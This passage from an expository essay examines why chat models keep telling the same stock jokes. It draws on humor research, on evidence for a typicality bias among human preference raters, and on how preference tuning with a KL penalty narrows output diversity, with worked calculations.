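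Xie and colleagues connected surprisal with broken expectations and uncertainty with Raskin's theory, because a setup that fits two scripts should leave more ways to continue. They then tested whether the two measures could separate 1,526 two-sentence jokes from 1,526 pairs of ordinary sentences. Jokes tended to score higher on both, but the overlap was large. Guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time. A classifier using uncertainty alone was right 57.4 percent of the time, one using surprisal alone 55.7 percent, and one using both 58.3 percent. A classifier using only the words in the texts reached 82.3 percent, and adding both measures raised this only to 83.7 percent.

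The result is weak partly because surprisal doesn't distinguish a good punchline from a random one. If the answer to the atoms question were "Because Tuesday umbrella", its surprisal would be very high. *Pun Generation with Surprise* (2019) deals with this by requiring a pun word to be both unexpected next to its immediate neighbors and related to the wider context. The first requirement corresponds to incongruity and the second to its resolution.

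The test also measured whether a text is a joke, not how funny it is. People can recognize a joke without being amused by it, and *What's in a pun?* treats these as separate abilities.

### Ambiguity and distinctiveness in puns

Kao, Levy and Goodman (2013), in *The Funny Thing About Incongruity*, tried to predict how funny a sentence is, using puns on words that sound alike. In one example, "The magician got so mad he pulled his hare out," the last part can be about a rabbit or about hair. Kao and colleagues modeled a reader working out which meaning, m₁ or m₂, the sentence is about. The reader assumes that some words are relevant to the meaning and the rest are there by chance, but doesn't know which are which.

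This model gives two measures:

ambiguity = −P(m₁) log P(m₁) − P(m₂) log P(m₂)

distinctiveness = KL(F₁, F₂) + KL(F₂, F₁)

P(m₁) and P(m₂) are the probabilities of the two meanings given the words of the sentence. Ambiguity is zero when only one meaning is possible and highest, about 0.69, when both are equally likely. F₁ is the probability distribution over which words are relevant if the first meaning is right, and F₂ is the same for the second. Distinctiveness uses KL, the same divergence as in the RLHF penalty, to measure how much F₁ and F₂ differ, so it is high when different words support each meaning. Ambiguity alone is not enough to make a sentence funny. "I went to the bank" has two meanings, but no separate groups of words point to them.

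To estimate these probabilities, Kao and colleagues asked 200 people how closely pairs of words were related. Another 100 people rated how funny 235 sentences were, including 65 puns. When the researchers replaced "magician" with "professor" in the hare sentence, ambiguity hardly changed, but distinctiveness fell from 3.4 to 2.7 because only the word "hare" itself still suggested a rabbit. The funniness score fell from 1.71 to 0.33. Ordinary sentences about hares or hair scored about −0.4. Another altered pun had almost the maximum ambiguity but was barely funnier than average.

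Together the two measures explained 14.5 percent of the variation in funniness. This figure is slightly inflated because Kao and colleagues chose two of the model's settings to maximize it. The model ignores word order, so it missed jokes that depend on a set phrase, such as one about successful actors who were "on a role". A 2016 study by the same researchers used 435 sentences. According to Linglib, a library of formalized linguistic theories, the study found that ambiguity distinguishes puns from other sentences and that distinctiveness predicts which puns are funnier.

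The atoms joke should do well on both measures, although "make up" is one phrase with two meanings rather than two words that sound alike. The joke depends on both "trust," which suggests lying, and "atoms," which suggests the composition of matter.

### Predictable to the teller, surprising to the listener

The two sets of measures give different results for a stock joke. Suppose a model was never trained on the atoms joke and gives the five words of "Because they make up everything" probabilities of 90, 90, 2, 30 and 10 percent. Treating each word as one token, the average surprisal is about 1.5. If a model was trained on many copies of the joke and gives each word 99 percent, the average is 0.01, lower than for most ordinary prose. The model's uncertainty is also close to zero, but ambiguity and distinctiveness stay the same because "trust" and "atoms" still point to different meanings.

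Surprisal measures how unexpected a text is to a particular reader, so it depends on what that reader remembers. A stock joke can therefore contain a strong incongruity and still have a completely predictable punchline. GPT-2's training data presumably included many well-known jokes, and Xie and colleagues did not separate these from new ones, which may be another reason why the jokes in their study were hard to tell from ordinary text. A training reward based on surprisal would likewise depend on which model measured it.

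A comedian knows the punchline in advance, and this doesn't spoil the joke for the audience. Similarly, a tuned model that gives the atoms joke a very high probability will repeat it, but a listener won't necessarily find it dull. That depends on whether the listener has heard it before, and on how much that matters.

### Hearing a joke again

On a strict reading of Suls's model, a joke should stop being funny once the listener knows how it ends. Boylan tested this with 181 students, who each read 210 short sentences, most of them puns. Three of the puns appeared five times each, about 40 sentences apart. The students rated each sentence from 0 to 6 on both how amused they felt (mirth) and how good an example of humor it was (appraisal).

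| | First reading | Fifth reading |
|---|---|---|
| Mirth, puns | 2.52 | 1.73 |
| Appraisal, puns | 2.83 | 2.28 |
| Mirth, sentences without a pun | 0.69 | 0.45 |

Mirth fell by 31 percent and appraisal by 19 percent. Even on the fifth reading, the puns were much funnier than sentences without a pun. Boylan also measured how different the two meanings of each pun were. Puns with very different meanings amused the students more at first, but this advantage in mirth faded with repetition and was no longer significant by the fourth reading. They kept their advantage in appraisal through all five readings. People seem able to tire of a clever joke and still recognize that it is clever.

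Earlier experiments support this. In 1986 Igor Gavanski showed people cartoons up to five times and found that their mirth fell slowly, while their overall assessment of the cartoons did not change significantly. He also argued that people asked how funny something is tend to report its quality rather than their amusement. This could explain why some studies found that jokes did not seem less funny when repeated. Suls, for example, had students rate 24 jokes three times over about three months, and their ratings did not fall significantly overall.

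Familiarity may even help. In another of Boylan's studies, people rated the puns they already knew as funnier than the ones they didn't, but Boylan could not tell whether familiarity made puns funnier or good puns simply circulated more widely. Sascha Topolinski's experiments give better evidence because they controlled what people saw. In *A processing fluency-account of funniness* (2013), people read important nouns from a punchline before they read the joke. Boylan reports that the joke seemed funnier if they had read the nouns one or 15 minutes earlier, but not immediately before.

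Topolinski's explanation is that people enjoy a joke more when they understand it quickly and easily. PsyPost's *Comedy is funnier when it is easier to process* reports four further experiments on this idea, including one in which 248 students rated memes that were either clear or deliberately faded. But ease alone can't explain how repetition affects enjoyment. Boylan's students needed 4.9 seconds to understand a pun the first time and only 2.2 seconds the fifth time, yet they enjoyed it less. Seeing a few words from a punchline in advance makes a joke easier to understand without giving it away, whereas repeating the whole joke makes it easier but also gives it away.

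All of these ratings come from people who read jokes alone in an experiment. Someone who asks a chatbot for a joke usually hopes for one they haven't heard, so a repeat may disappoint them more than the ratings suggest.

### Three meanings of "safe"

People often call chatbots' jokes "safe", which can mean at least three things. A joke can be familiar, meaning it is already widely told. It can be inoffensive, meaning hardly anyone would object to it. Or it can be unlikely to fall flat, even if few listeners would love it.

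The atoms joke is safe in the first two senses. Whether it is safe in the third depends on the audience, because a joke can fail in two ways. A listener may not recognize it as a joke or may not understand it, and a stock joke with a simple pun protects well against this. A listener may also understand the joke but not care for it, and here simplicity may be a disadvantage. *Pleasures of the Mind*, a study of why people enjoy jokes and puzzles, describes a feeling of virtuosity that comes from understanding something clever, and finds that people feel it less often when anyone could understand the joke.

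A pun can be harmless without being familiar. Giora (2002) uses "Sofa so good", the name of a London furniture shop, to illustrate what she calls optimal innovation, in which a new expression calls a familiar one to mind, here "so far so good". A new joke can therefore use very familiar material, and the first sense of "safe" depends on whether the whole joke is already in circulation. A new pun is also more likely to fail than a familiar one. ChatGPT's joke about a cat that raised its paw to catch a snowflake was apparently new and inoffensive, but it wasn't funny.

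A well-worn joke about a stupid or drunken foreigner is both familiar and offensive. Such material can also be predictable to models. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) found that harmful punchlines were more predictable than harmless ones for some models. A preference for familiar text alone would not eliminate these jokes, so if chatbots rarely tell them, there must be another reason.

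An anti-joke sets up a joke and then gives a plain answer. The best-known example is the chicken that crosses the road to get to the other side. It is very familiar and inoffensive, yet many listeners would hardly call it funny. It also fits the theories poorly, because the text has only one script and the answer would be unremarkable in ordinary conversation. The answer is incongruous because the listener expects a joke, so a model's surprisal would depend on whether the prompt had asked for one.

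The third sense of "safe" matters for preference tuning because raters compare answers and do not record how strongly they feel. Suppose everyone would rate joke A 3 out of 6, while 45 percent would rate joke B 6 and the rest would rate it 1. Joke B has the higher average, 3.25, but 55 percent of raters would choose A. A reward model fitted to these choices would give A the higher score, even if both jokes were new and neither offended anyone. If the share who loved B rose to 55 percent, most raters would choose B. Comparisons therefore favor the joke that more people prefer, which is often but not always the one least likely to fall flat.

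When a rater decides which of two chatbot answers is better, the judgment seems closer to Boylan's appraisal than to mirth. Someone who has heard the atoms joke too often to laugh at it could still recognize that it's well made and prefer it to a new joke that doesn't quite work.

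## Whether human raters favour familiar text

Zhang and colleagues argue for the common explanation of the repeated jokes, which is that people comparing two equally good answers tend to choose the more familiar one. Earlier researchers had mostly attributed mode collapse to reward models or the training algorithm. But if raters have this typicality bias, even a perfect reward model and a perfect algorithm would narrow a model's answers, because they would reproduce the raters' bias.

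### Psychological reasons to expect the bias

Zhang and colleagues draw on several ideas from psychology. The mere-exposure effect, which Robert Zajonc described in 1968, is that people like something more after they have encountered it. Processing fluency is how easily people take something in, and they tend to judge easy text as truer and better. According to schema congruity theory, people accept information with less scrutiny when it fits what they expect. A rater has probably heard a stock joke before and understands it at once, so all of these effects should lead the rater to favor it.

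Research on humor only partly supports the idea. Scientific American's *Spoilers Can Make a Joke Funnier* uses fluency to explain why running gags work, but Boylan's students were less amused by a pun on the fifth reading than on the first. Text can also be easy to read without being predictable. In one experiment that PsyPost describes, people chose between two similar punchlines, and in some pairs only one rhymed. A rhyme may make a line easier to take in even if a language model would assign a plainer word a higher probability.

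People also seem to like small departures from what they know. In *Optimal Innovation & Pleasure*, Giora (2002) asked people which of four phrases they liked best. They preferred "Body and sole" to the familiar "Body and soul". "Bodies and souls" came third, and "Bobby and Saul", which hardly recalls the original, came last. If people simply preferred familiar text, "Body and soul" would have come first.

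### Estimating the bias

To measure how typical a text is, Zhang and colleagues use the probability that a base model gives it, which is generally higher for conventional wording. They then split the reward for an answer y into parts:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α × log p_base(y) + ε

Here r_true(y) is how well the answer does its task, p_base(y) is its probability under the base model, α is the weight that raters give to typicality, and ε is noise that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Familiarity makes no difference if α is zero, but if α is positive, the more predictable of two equally good answers earns the higher reward.

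Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a public dataset from the chip company Nvidia. To build it, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023, *HelpSteer*) had a 43-billion-parameter model write four answers to each of about 10,000 prompts. Instead of choosing between two answers, around 200 American annotators rated each one separately from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

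Zhang and colleagues treated helpfulness as the reward and correctness as the true quality of an answer. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and calculated each answer's average log-probability per token under two base models. They then used logistic regression to estimate how well the difference in log-probability predicted which answer had the higher helpfulness rating. They repeated this with all 28,283 pairs, adjusting for differences in correctness.

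| Base model | Pairs | α | Chance that the more predictable answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Equal correctness | 0.57 | 59% |
| GLM-4.5 | Equal correctness | 0.65 | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | All, adjusted | 0.46 | 64% |
| GLM-4.5 | All, adjusted | 0.49 | 65% |

The last column, calculated from the paper's odds ratios, gives the probability that raters prefer an answer one standard deviation more predictable than an equally correct rival. This probability is higher in the full set, despite the smaller α, because the answers there differ more in predictability. All four estimates are many times larger than their standard errors, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance. The effect is moderate, since raters still preferred the less predictable answer in about 40 percent of such pairs.

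### From a small bias to a sharper distribution

In the exact solution for preference tuning, each answer's new probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues assume that tuning starts from the base model. Putting their formula for the reward into the exponential gives three factors:

exp(r(y)/β) = exp(r_true(y)/β) × exp(α × log p_base(y)/β) × exp(ε/β)

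The exponential undoes the logarithm, so the middle factor is p_base(y) raised to the power α/β. The final factor is the same for every answer to the prompt and disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Multiplying what remains by the starting probability, p_base(y), adds 1 to the power:

p_tuned(y) ∝ p_base(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Among equally good answers, the last factor is also constant, so only the base model's probabilities matter. If α is zero, the power is 1 and the answers keep their original shares. If α is positive, the power is greater than 1, so common answers become more likely and rare ones less likely. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature, except that it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens. As the power grows, the tuned model gets closer to always giving the base model's most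 likely answer.

Tuning normally starts from the SFT model instead, and the bias then multiplies that model's probability for each answer by p_base(y)^(α/β). Tuning still favors answers that are more probable under the base model, but SFT may already have changed which joke is most probable.

Suppose a base model knows five equally good jokes and tells them 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent of the time. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the power is 6.7. The third column of the table shows the result of applying this power to these shares.

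| Joke | Before tuning | After tuning, α applied to the whole joke | After tuning, α applied per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 73% | 34% |
| B | 25% | 21.5% | 26% |
| C | 20% | 5% | 19% |
| D | 15% | 0.7% | 13% |
| E | 10% | 0.05% | 7% |

The effective number of jokes falls from 4.4 to 1.7, and joke E almost disappears even though it is as good as joke A. But the calculation is only illustrative, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

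If each joke is 15 tokens long, its average log-probability is one fifteenth of the total. An α of 0.57 per token then corresponds to 0.038 for the whole joke, and the power drops from 6.7 to 1.38. The shares would hardly change, and the effective number of jokes would fall only to 4.1 (last column). Raters would choose joke A over joke E 51 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent if an α of 0.57 applied to the whole joke.

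The HelpSteer estimate therefore doesn't establish that the bias is strong enough to make a model repeat one joke. On the per-token reading, a similar amount of repetition would require a much stronger bias or a much smaller β. At a β of 0.01, for example, the power would be 4.8.

The result also depends on the assumption that the jokes are equally good. Even if α applies to the whole joke, joke E can become as common as joke A if its true reward is 0.74 points higher. This difference is large but not enormous, since raters without a typicality bias would prefer joke E about 68 percent of the time. Without the bias, an advantage of 0.11 points would be enough. Zhang and colleagues note that their argument requires only approximately equal quality, but one very good joke could still overcome the bias.

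The derivation also predicts that, if the jokes are about equally good, the one a tuned model tells most often should also be the one its base model tells most often. Researchers could test this by checking whether the base model behind a chatbot already tells the atoms joke more than any other. Parikh's finding that models rarely favor the most frequent word doesn't refute the prediction, because a word can be rare in general and still be a likely response to "pick a word".

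### Whether predictable answers deserve their scores

HelpSteer is a poor guide to how people rate jokes. Wang and colleagues deliberately included many prompts that asked the model to rewrite, summarize, classify or extract information from a text, and the average prompt was about 2,500 characters long. The dataset also covers brainstorming and open-ended writing, which may include a few requests for jokes, but humor is not one of its categories. A joke may depend on the kind of surprising word that would often be a mistake in a summary.

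Two equally correct answers can also differ in quality. The correctness rating covers whether an answer includes the relevant facts without errors, so one answer can be much clearer than another with the same rating. Correctness was the strongest predictor of helpfulness in HelpSteer, with a correlation of 0.85. Coherence, which Wang and colleagues define as consistency and clarity of expression, had a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness, so it is an obvious candidate for why one of two equally correct answers gets a higher helpfulness rating.

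This is a serious problem for the estimate of α. Wang and colleagues, who created the dataset, used perplexity under a base model as an automatic measure of coherence for their own models' answers. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token, so it falls as that average rises. Zhang and colleagues' measure of typicality is therefore almost the same as Wang and colleagues' measure of coherence. Raters who cared only about clear writing, not familiarity, could produce a positive α.

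Length may also contribute. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) reports that longer responses have higher average log-probabilities, at least among the long chains of reasoning it examines. In HelpSteer, raters also scored more verbose answers as somewhat more helpful, with a correlation of 0.26. Some of the apparent preference for typical text could therefore be a preference for longer answers. HelpSteer includes coherence and verbosity ratings for every answer, so researchers could match pairs on these too and see how much of α remains.

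The reason raters prefer predictable text may matter for jokes, even though it doesn't for the kinds of answers in HelpSteer. If raters reward predictable answers because they are clear, the reward still rises with the base model's probability, and tuning still sharpens the distribution. But a famous joke and a new one can be equally clear. Raters would then have a reason to choose the famous one if they like familiarity, but not if they only like clarity.

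How a developer should respond depends partly on why raters favour familiar jokes. ChatGPT's joke about the cat and the snowflake didn't work, so a rater would have been right to prefer the atoms joke. Training a reward model to ignore such preferences would make the jokes more varied but worse.

### Other datasets and later work

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in four more preference datasets. They drew 2,500 pairs from each and counted how often the preferred answer had the higher probability under a base model. Across five base models, this happened in roughly 54 to 62 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance.

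This is weaker evidence than the HelpSteer regression because most of these datasets have no separate correctness rating. A correct answer may be more predictable than a wrong one, so raters who chose only by accuracy could produce the same numbers. Larger base models also tended to show higher rates. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a stronger typicality effect, but it would also happen if larger models were better at predicting good answers. One of the datasets, UltraFeedback, contains judgments from GPT-4, so it can't directly show what people prefer.

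Another of the four was HelpSteer2, the successor to HelpSteer. For a later extension, annotators compared answers and explained their choices in writing. According to *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), only 5.9 percent of the explanations mentioned style, while 90.1 percent mentioned factors close to the HelpSteer ratings, such as helpfulness and clarity. Nvidia had told the annotators to focus on substance. But their explanations don't rule out a typicality bias, because people may prefer familiar text without realising why.

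Zhang and colleagues presented their paper in 2026 at ICML, a major machine learning conference. Other papers from that year mostly repeat the finding without retesting it. For example, in its review of earlier work, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) lists the bias as a root cause of mode collapse.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, also accept the result, but they studied a different stage of training. They trained four small chat models to imitate people's answers to large social surveys. Before SFT, two answers from the same model matched too often in three of the four, typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did. With enough examples, SFT brought all four close to the human rate.

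In SFT, more data gives the model a better picture of how varied people's answers are. More data would not fix a typicality bias in preference tuning, because it gives a more accurate estimate of what raters prefer, including any preference for familiar text. Skobelev and colleagues note that such effects persist as preference data grows.

### Predictability and funniness

Jokes tend to be less predictable than ordinary text, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the bias toward familiar text applied to humor in the same way. *Dark & Stormy* (2025), a study of deliberately bad opening sentences for novels, cites earlier findings that humorous headlines have higher perplexity than serious ones and that replacing a joke's unlikely words with more predictable ones can remove the humor.

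*Pun Generation with Surprise* compared people's funniness ratings of individual sentences with a measure of how unusual each sentence was. The measure is a sentence's average surprisal, adjusted for how rare its words are, so unexpected combinations of words score high. In two sets of puns and ordinary sentences, unusualness correlated with funniness at 0.37 and 0.36. Among the puns alone, the correlations fell to 0.20 and 0.11, and neither was statistically significant.

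The result for puns alone is more relevant, since someone rating two answers to a joke request is normally choosing between jokes. It gives no sign that people prefer the more predictable pun. But the two sets had 33 and 141 puns, too few to reliably detect a small preference in either direction.

### Ratings of cartoon captions

Much larger samples come from the *New Yorker*, which publishes a cartoon without a caption each week and asks readers to write one. Thousands of people respond to each cartoon, so researchers can compare many jokes about the same picture.

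In *Inside Jokes*, Shahaf, Horvitz and Mankoff (2015) first compared captions that made the same joke in different words. One cartoon showed a salesman with a car that had animal legs, and several captions played on the word "horsepower". Paid online workers ranked captions of similar length by how funny they were. The researchers kept the 754 pairs on which at least 80 percent of the workers agreed, and measured the captions' perplexity with simple language models that predict a word from up to three words before it.

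When two people told the same joke, workers tended to prefer the more predictable wording, as we would expect from Zhang and colleagues' hypothesis. The funnier caption had the higher perplexity in only about 46 percent of these pairs. Funnier captions were also easier to read.

The preference did not carry over to different jokes. In 4,184 pairs that weren't restricted to the same joke, the funnier caption had the higher perplexity about 52 percent of the time, a small but significant reversal. The funnier caption still had simpler grammar. People may like plain wording without liking predictable jokes. If so, typicality bias could better explain why chatbots tell a joke in its usual words than why they keep choosing the same joke.

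A caption can also be surprising as a joke even when its wording is predictable. "And the gas mileage is incredible" is an ordinary line for a car salesman, and is funny only because the car in the picture has legs. Shahaf and colleagues found that workers often preferred such bland captions to ones that were funny by themselves. Their language models had no information about the picture, so they could not measure this kind of surprise.

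The best evidence that people prefer familiar jokes comes from Radev, Stent and colleagues (2015), in *Humor in Collective Discourse*. They measured familiarity by how much a caption resembled the other captions for the same cartoon, rather than with a language model. People often think of the same joke independently. Shahaf and colleagues found that 17 percent of entrants captioning a cartoon of a car with legs joked about a "hybrid".

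Radev and colleagues used several methods to pick captions for 50 cartoons and had seven online workers judge each pair. They scored each method by the average number of votes for its caption minus the votes against:

| Caption | Average vote margin |
|---|---|
| Official contest winner | +1.78 |
| Most central, with wording close to many others | +0.59 |
| Least similar to the average caption | −1.26 |
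| From a small group of similar captions | −2.85 |

Workers clearly preferred common ideas to unusual ones. But relevance or quality may explain this preference, since an unusual caption may have little to do with the cartoon and a good joke may occur to many people. The editors' winning captions also did much better than the most central ones, so the most typical joke was not generally the funniest.

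These studies measure typicality within a set of new captions. No worker chose between a new caption and one they had heard for years, which is the choice that matters for the atoms joke. In a more direct test, people would compare stock jokes with unfamiliar jokes of the same form, after a separate group had rated how well each joke worked on first hearing.

### Crowds and experts

The largest collection of humor ratings comes from the same contest. *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) presents about 284 million ratings of 2.2 million captions. The paper is by a different group from the one that proposed typicality bias. Readers rated each caption as unfunny (1), somewhat funny (2) or funny (3). The average was 1.21, and even the ten best captions for each cartoon averaged 1.82.

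The researchers tested whether other people could recognize the captions that readers had liked. When paid workers compared a caption from a cartoon's top ten with one ranked around 1,000th, they picked the higher-ranked caption only about 61 percent of the time. They did no better when comparing groups of ten, but a former *New Yorker* cartoon editor chose the higher-ranked group 94 percent of the time. Experts also seem to agree with one another, as *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025) reports strong agreement among five well-known figures from the caption contest.

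This gap makes Zhang and colleagues' argument more plausible for jokes. The bias they describe matters most when raters see little difference in quality. If ordinary raters can barely distinguish a very good caption from a mediocre one, they will see more pairs of jokes as nearly tied than an expert would, and a slight preference for familiar wording could decide which they choose.

The choice of raters can also change which jokes a model learns to tell. When Zhang, Jain and colleagues compared captions by Claude 3 Opus with the top human captions, workers preferred Claude's 35 percent of the time and the editor preferred them 1.6 percent of the time. The editor found the human captions better phrased and more concise.

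### Training on humor ratings

If humour ratings had a strong typicality bias, training on them should make a model's jokes less varied. Zhang, Jain and colleagues used the caption ratings to tune a 7-billion-parameter Mistral chat model. For each pair, they chose two captions for the same cartoon with very different average ratings, and they trained the model to prefer the higher-rated one. They then had each version of the model write ten captions for each of 91 other cartoons and used embeddings to measure how much the captions differed in meaning.

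| Source of captions | Diversity score |
|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.53 |
| After SFT on captions | 0.58 |
| After RLHF | 0.60 |
| After DPO | 0.71 |
| People | about 0.75 |

Preference tuning made the captions more varied, and DPO made them almost as varied as human captions. The writing didn't get worse as variety increased. When a version of GPT-4 compared the best caption from each group, the DPO model's caption beat the best of a group of middle-ranked human captions for 30 percent of cartoons, up from 13 percent for the original model. On a separate measure based on word overlap, DPO again increased variety, while RLHF made almost no difference.

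The researchers suggest that DPO increased variety because the training data contained many different human captions for each cartoon. The original model had already been trained as an assistant, so DPO could have partly restored variety the model had lost earlier. Either way, learning from human judgments of humor doesn't have to narrow the range of a model's jokes.

The same reward model did reduce variety when the researchers used it for best-of-N sampling, in which the original model writes several captions and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The diversity score fell from 0.53 to 0.49. Always choosing the highest score can narrow the results even without a typicality bias, so the drop could come from the selection rule as much as from the raters' taste.

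## How training turns a mild preference into near-certainty

Like best-of-N sampling, preference tuning can narrow a model's answers even if raters have no typicality bias. Suppose a model tells jokes A and B equally often before tuning, and 60 percent of raters prefer A. The result is the same whether they find A funnier or just like shorter jokes.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60 percent preference for joke A over joke B corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. Tuning multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by exp(0.405/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. If β is 0.1, this factor is about 58. If the two jokes were equally likely before tuning, a fully tuned model tells A about 58 times for each time it tells B, which is about 98 percent of the times it tells either one.

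The rule for any two jokes is:

odds of A after tuning = odds of A before tuning × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

The raters' odds in this example are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and a β of 0.1 raises them to the tenth power. The table shows how often the tuned model tells joke A if the two jokes start out equally likely.

| β | 51% of raters prefer A | 60% of raters prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 69% |
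| 0.2 | 55% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 98% |
| 0.01 | 98% | over 99.99% |

The value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The table assumes that the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly and that training reaches the exact solution. Developers can stop training earlier, which leaves more variety.

The effect is also large with more jokes. Suppose a model starts with 25 equally likely jokes, and 60 percent of raters prefer the first to any one of the others, which they like equally. With β at 0.1, training raises the first joke's share from 4 to 71 percent and reduces the effective number of jokes from 25 to 2.

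We can also work backward from Jentzsch and Kersting's count, in which ChatGPT told the scarecrow joke 140 times, the cookie joke 79 times, and the rarest of its 25 favorites 5 times. If all 25 had been equally likely before tuning and β was 0.1, these counts would require only 58 percent of raters to prefer the scarecrow joke to the rarest one, and only 51 percent to prefer it to the cookie joke. OpenAI's actual settings may have been different, but the example shows that mild preferences can produce very uneven counts.

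Raising the temperature is a poor way to undo this. Bringing joke A back from 98 to 60 percent would take a temperature of 10, applied to whole jokes. Applied to single tokens, a temperature of only 1.9 already produced nonsense in Janus's examples. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 models and found that a few valid tokens tend to take most of the probability, followed by a long tail that mixes valid and invalid ones. A higher temperature moves probability into the whole tail, so it produces errors along with the rarer good answers. One of the paper's examples of a narrow distribution is GPT-5.5, which repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

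### Why the target is narrow

The training objective scores each answer separately, so a joke earns as much reward the thousandth time as the first. Always telling A even makes sense for a person who will hear only one joke, because more people prefer A. Repetition bothers people who ask again and reduces the variety of jokes the public hears, but the objective measures neither effect. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning in general. The pressure toward a few outcomes comes from maximizing average reward, and the KL penalty only pushes against it.

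GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the penalty is often too weak to preserve variety. They find that even with unlimited computing power, good data and perfect optimization, training at common settings would often put nearly all the probability on one kind of answer. In one example, two answers start out equally likely and differ in reward by 0.1, which corresponds to 52.5 percent of raters preferring the better one. With β at 0.001, a value they describe as common, the better answer becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

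Some researchers have tried to preserve variety by changing how the penalty measures distance. One alternative, forward KL, averages over the starting model's answers instead of the tuned model's, so it heavily penalizes a tuned model that stops giving a once-common answer. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the ideal solution under either version can be varied or narrow, depending mainly on the differences in reward, the starting probabilities and β.

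In the paper's simulations, a higher β preserved more of the good answers but also left more probability on bad ones. A developer who raised β to get more varied jokes would probably also get more jokes like the one about the cat and the snowflake.

Lowering β, which weakens the penalty, can help an unfamiliar joke if raters like it better. Suppose the starting model tells a stock joke 20 times as often as a new one, but 60 percent of raters prefer the new one. Counting only these two jokes, a tuned model still tells the stock joke 72 percent of the time when β is 0.2, but tells the new joke 74 percent of the time when β is 0.1. The two are equally likely when β is 0.405/log(20), or about 0.135.

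### Preference collapse

If 60 percent of people prefer joke A, one could argue that a model should tell A 60 percent of the time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use this standard in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* and show that RLHF generally fails to meet it, even with a perfect reward model. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the tuned model practically ignores a minority's preferences. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, a majority of 51 percent is enough to determine every answer.

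With a KL penalty, the starting model can cause the collapse. When β is 1, the formula for two jokes is:

share of A after tuning = s × q / (s × q + (1 − s) × (1 − q))

Here s is joke A's share before tuning, and q is the share of raters who prefer it. If s is 50 percent, the result is q, so the tuned model tells A as often as raters prefer it. But if s is 1 percent and q is 60 percent, the tuned model tells A only 1.5 percent of the time and nearly always tells B, even though most raters prefer A.

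Such uneven starting points may be common. Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that one answer was often overwhelmingly more likely than the other, while the reward models' preferences between the same answers were much milder. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible, since each additional token lowers the probability of the whole text.

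Jokes differ less in length, but memorization could have a similar effect. If a stock joke and a new joke are each 15 tokens long, and a model gives each token a probability of 99 percent in the stock joke and 50 percent in the new one, the stock joke is about 28,000 times as likely. New jokes could still be common overall because there are so many of them.

Xiao and colleagues tried to remove the starting model's influence by replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards varied output. In theory, the tuned model then matches the raters' preferences whichever model it starts from. But OPT-1.3B tuned this way wrote nonsense, with a perplexity above 2,300, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. They had to use the starting model again to identify which texts were plausible language. The revised method reduced the mismatch between the tuned models and their reward models by 29 to 41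 percent. The starting model evidently helps keep the text readable, even though it also passes on its bias toward certain answers.

Whether a model should match the split among its raters depends on why they disagree. If 40 percent of people really prefer joke B, telling both jokes serves more tastes. If everyone slightly prefers A but sometimes chooses carelessly, telling B 40 percent of the time gives people a worse joke only for the sake of variety. If each rater judges a pair only once, the comparisons can't distinguish these cases.

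### Equally good jokes

Tuning doesn't change the relative frequency of jokes with equal rewards, whatever the value of β. As GX-Chen and colleagues point out, this means it never helps a rare joke catch up with an equally good common one.

But users may still hear more repeats because tuning removes other answers. Suppose a base model answers a joke request with joke A 6 percent of the time, joke B 2 percent of the time and something other than a joke the rest of the time. If tuning removes only the answers that aren't jokes, A rises to 75 percent and B to 25 percent. The chance that two answers are the same joke rises from 0.4 to 62.5 percent, although the ratio of A to B hasn't changed.

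Exact ties must also be rare, because small errors in a reward model's scores can separate two jokes that raters like equally. With a low β, tuning amplifies these errors just as much as real preferences. This could make one model repetitive, but it doesn't explain why models from different companies tell the atoms joke. Unrelated errors should favor different jokes, so the agreement probably has a common cause, such as raters' taste or the text the models learned from.

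### How much variety each stage removes

Researchers can see what happens in practice by comparing versions of one model saved after each stage of training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) did this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* with Olmo 3, a model family with public weights and training data. They report that earlier studies traced the loss of diversity to different stages, including DPO for stories and SFT for reasoning.

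Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions of the model, each with 7 billion parameters. One was the base model. Three came from successive training stages of Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and three from those of Instruct, which answers directly. The other six, called RL-Zero, were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. For each prompt, the researchers drew 16 answers at temperature 0.6 and removed any written reasoning. They then measured variety as the average distance between the answers' embeddings, where distance is one minus cosine similarity.

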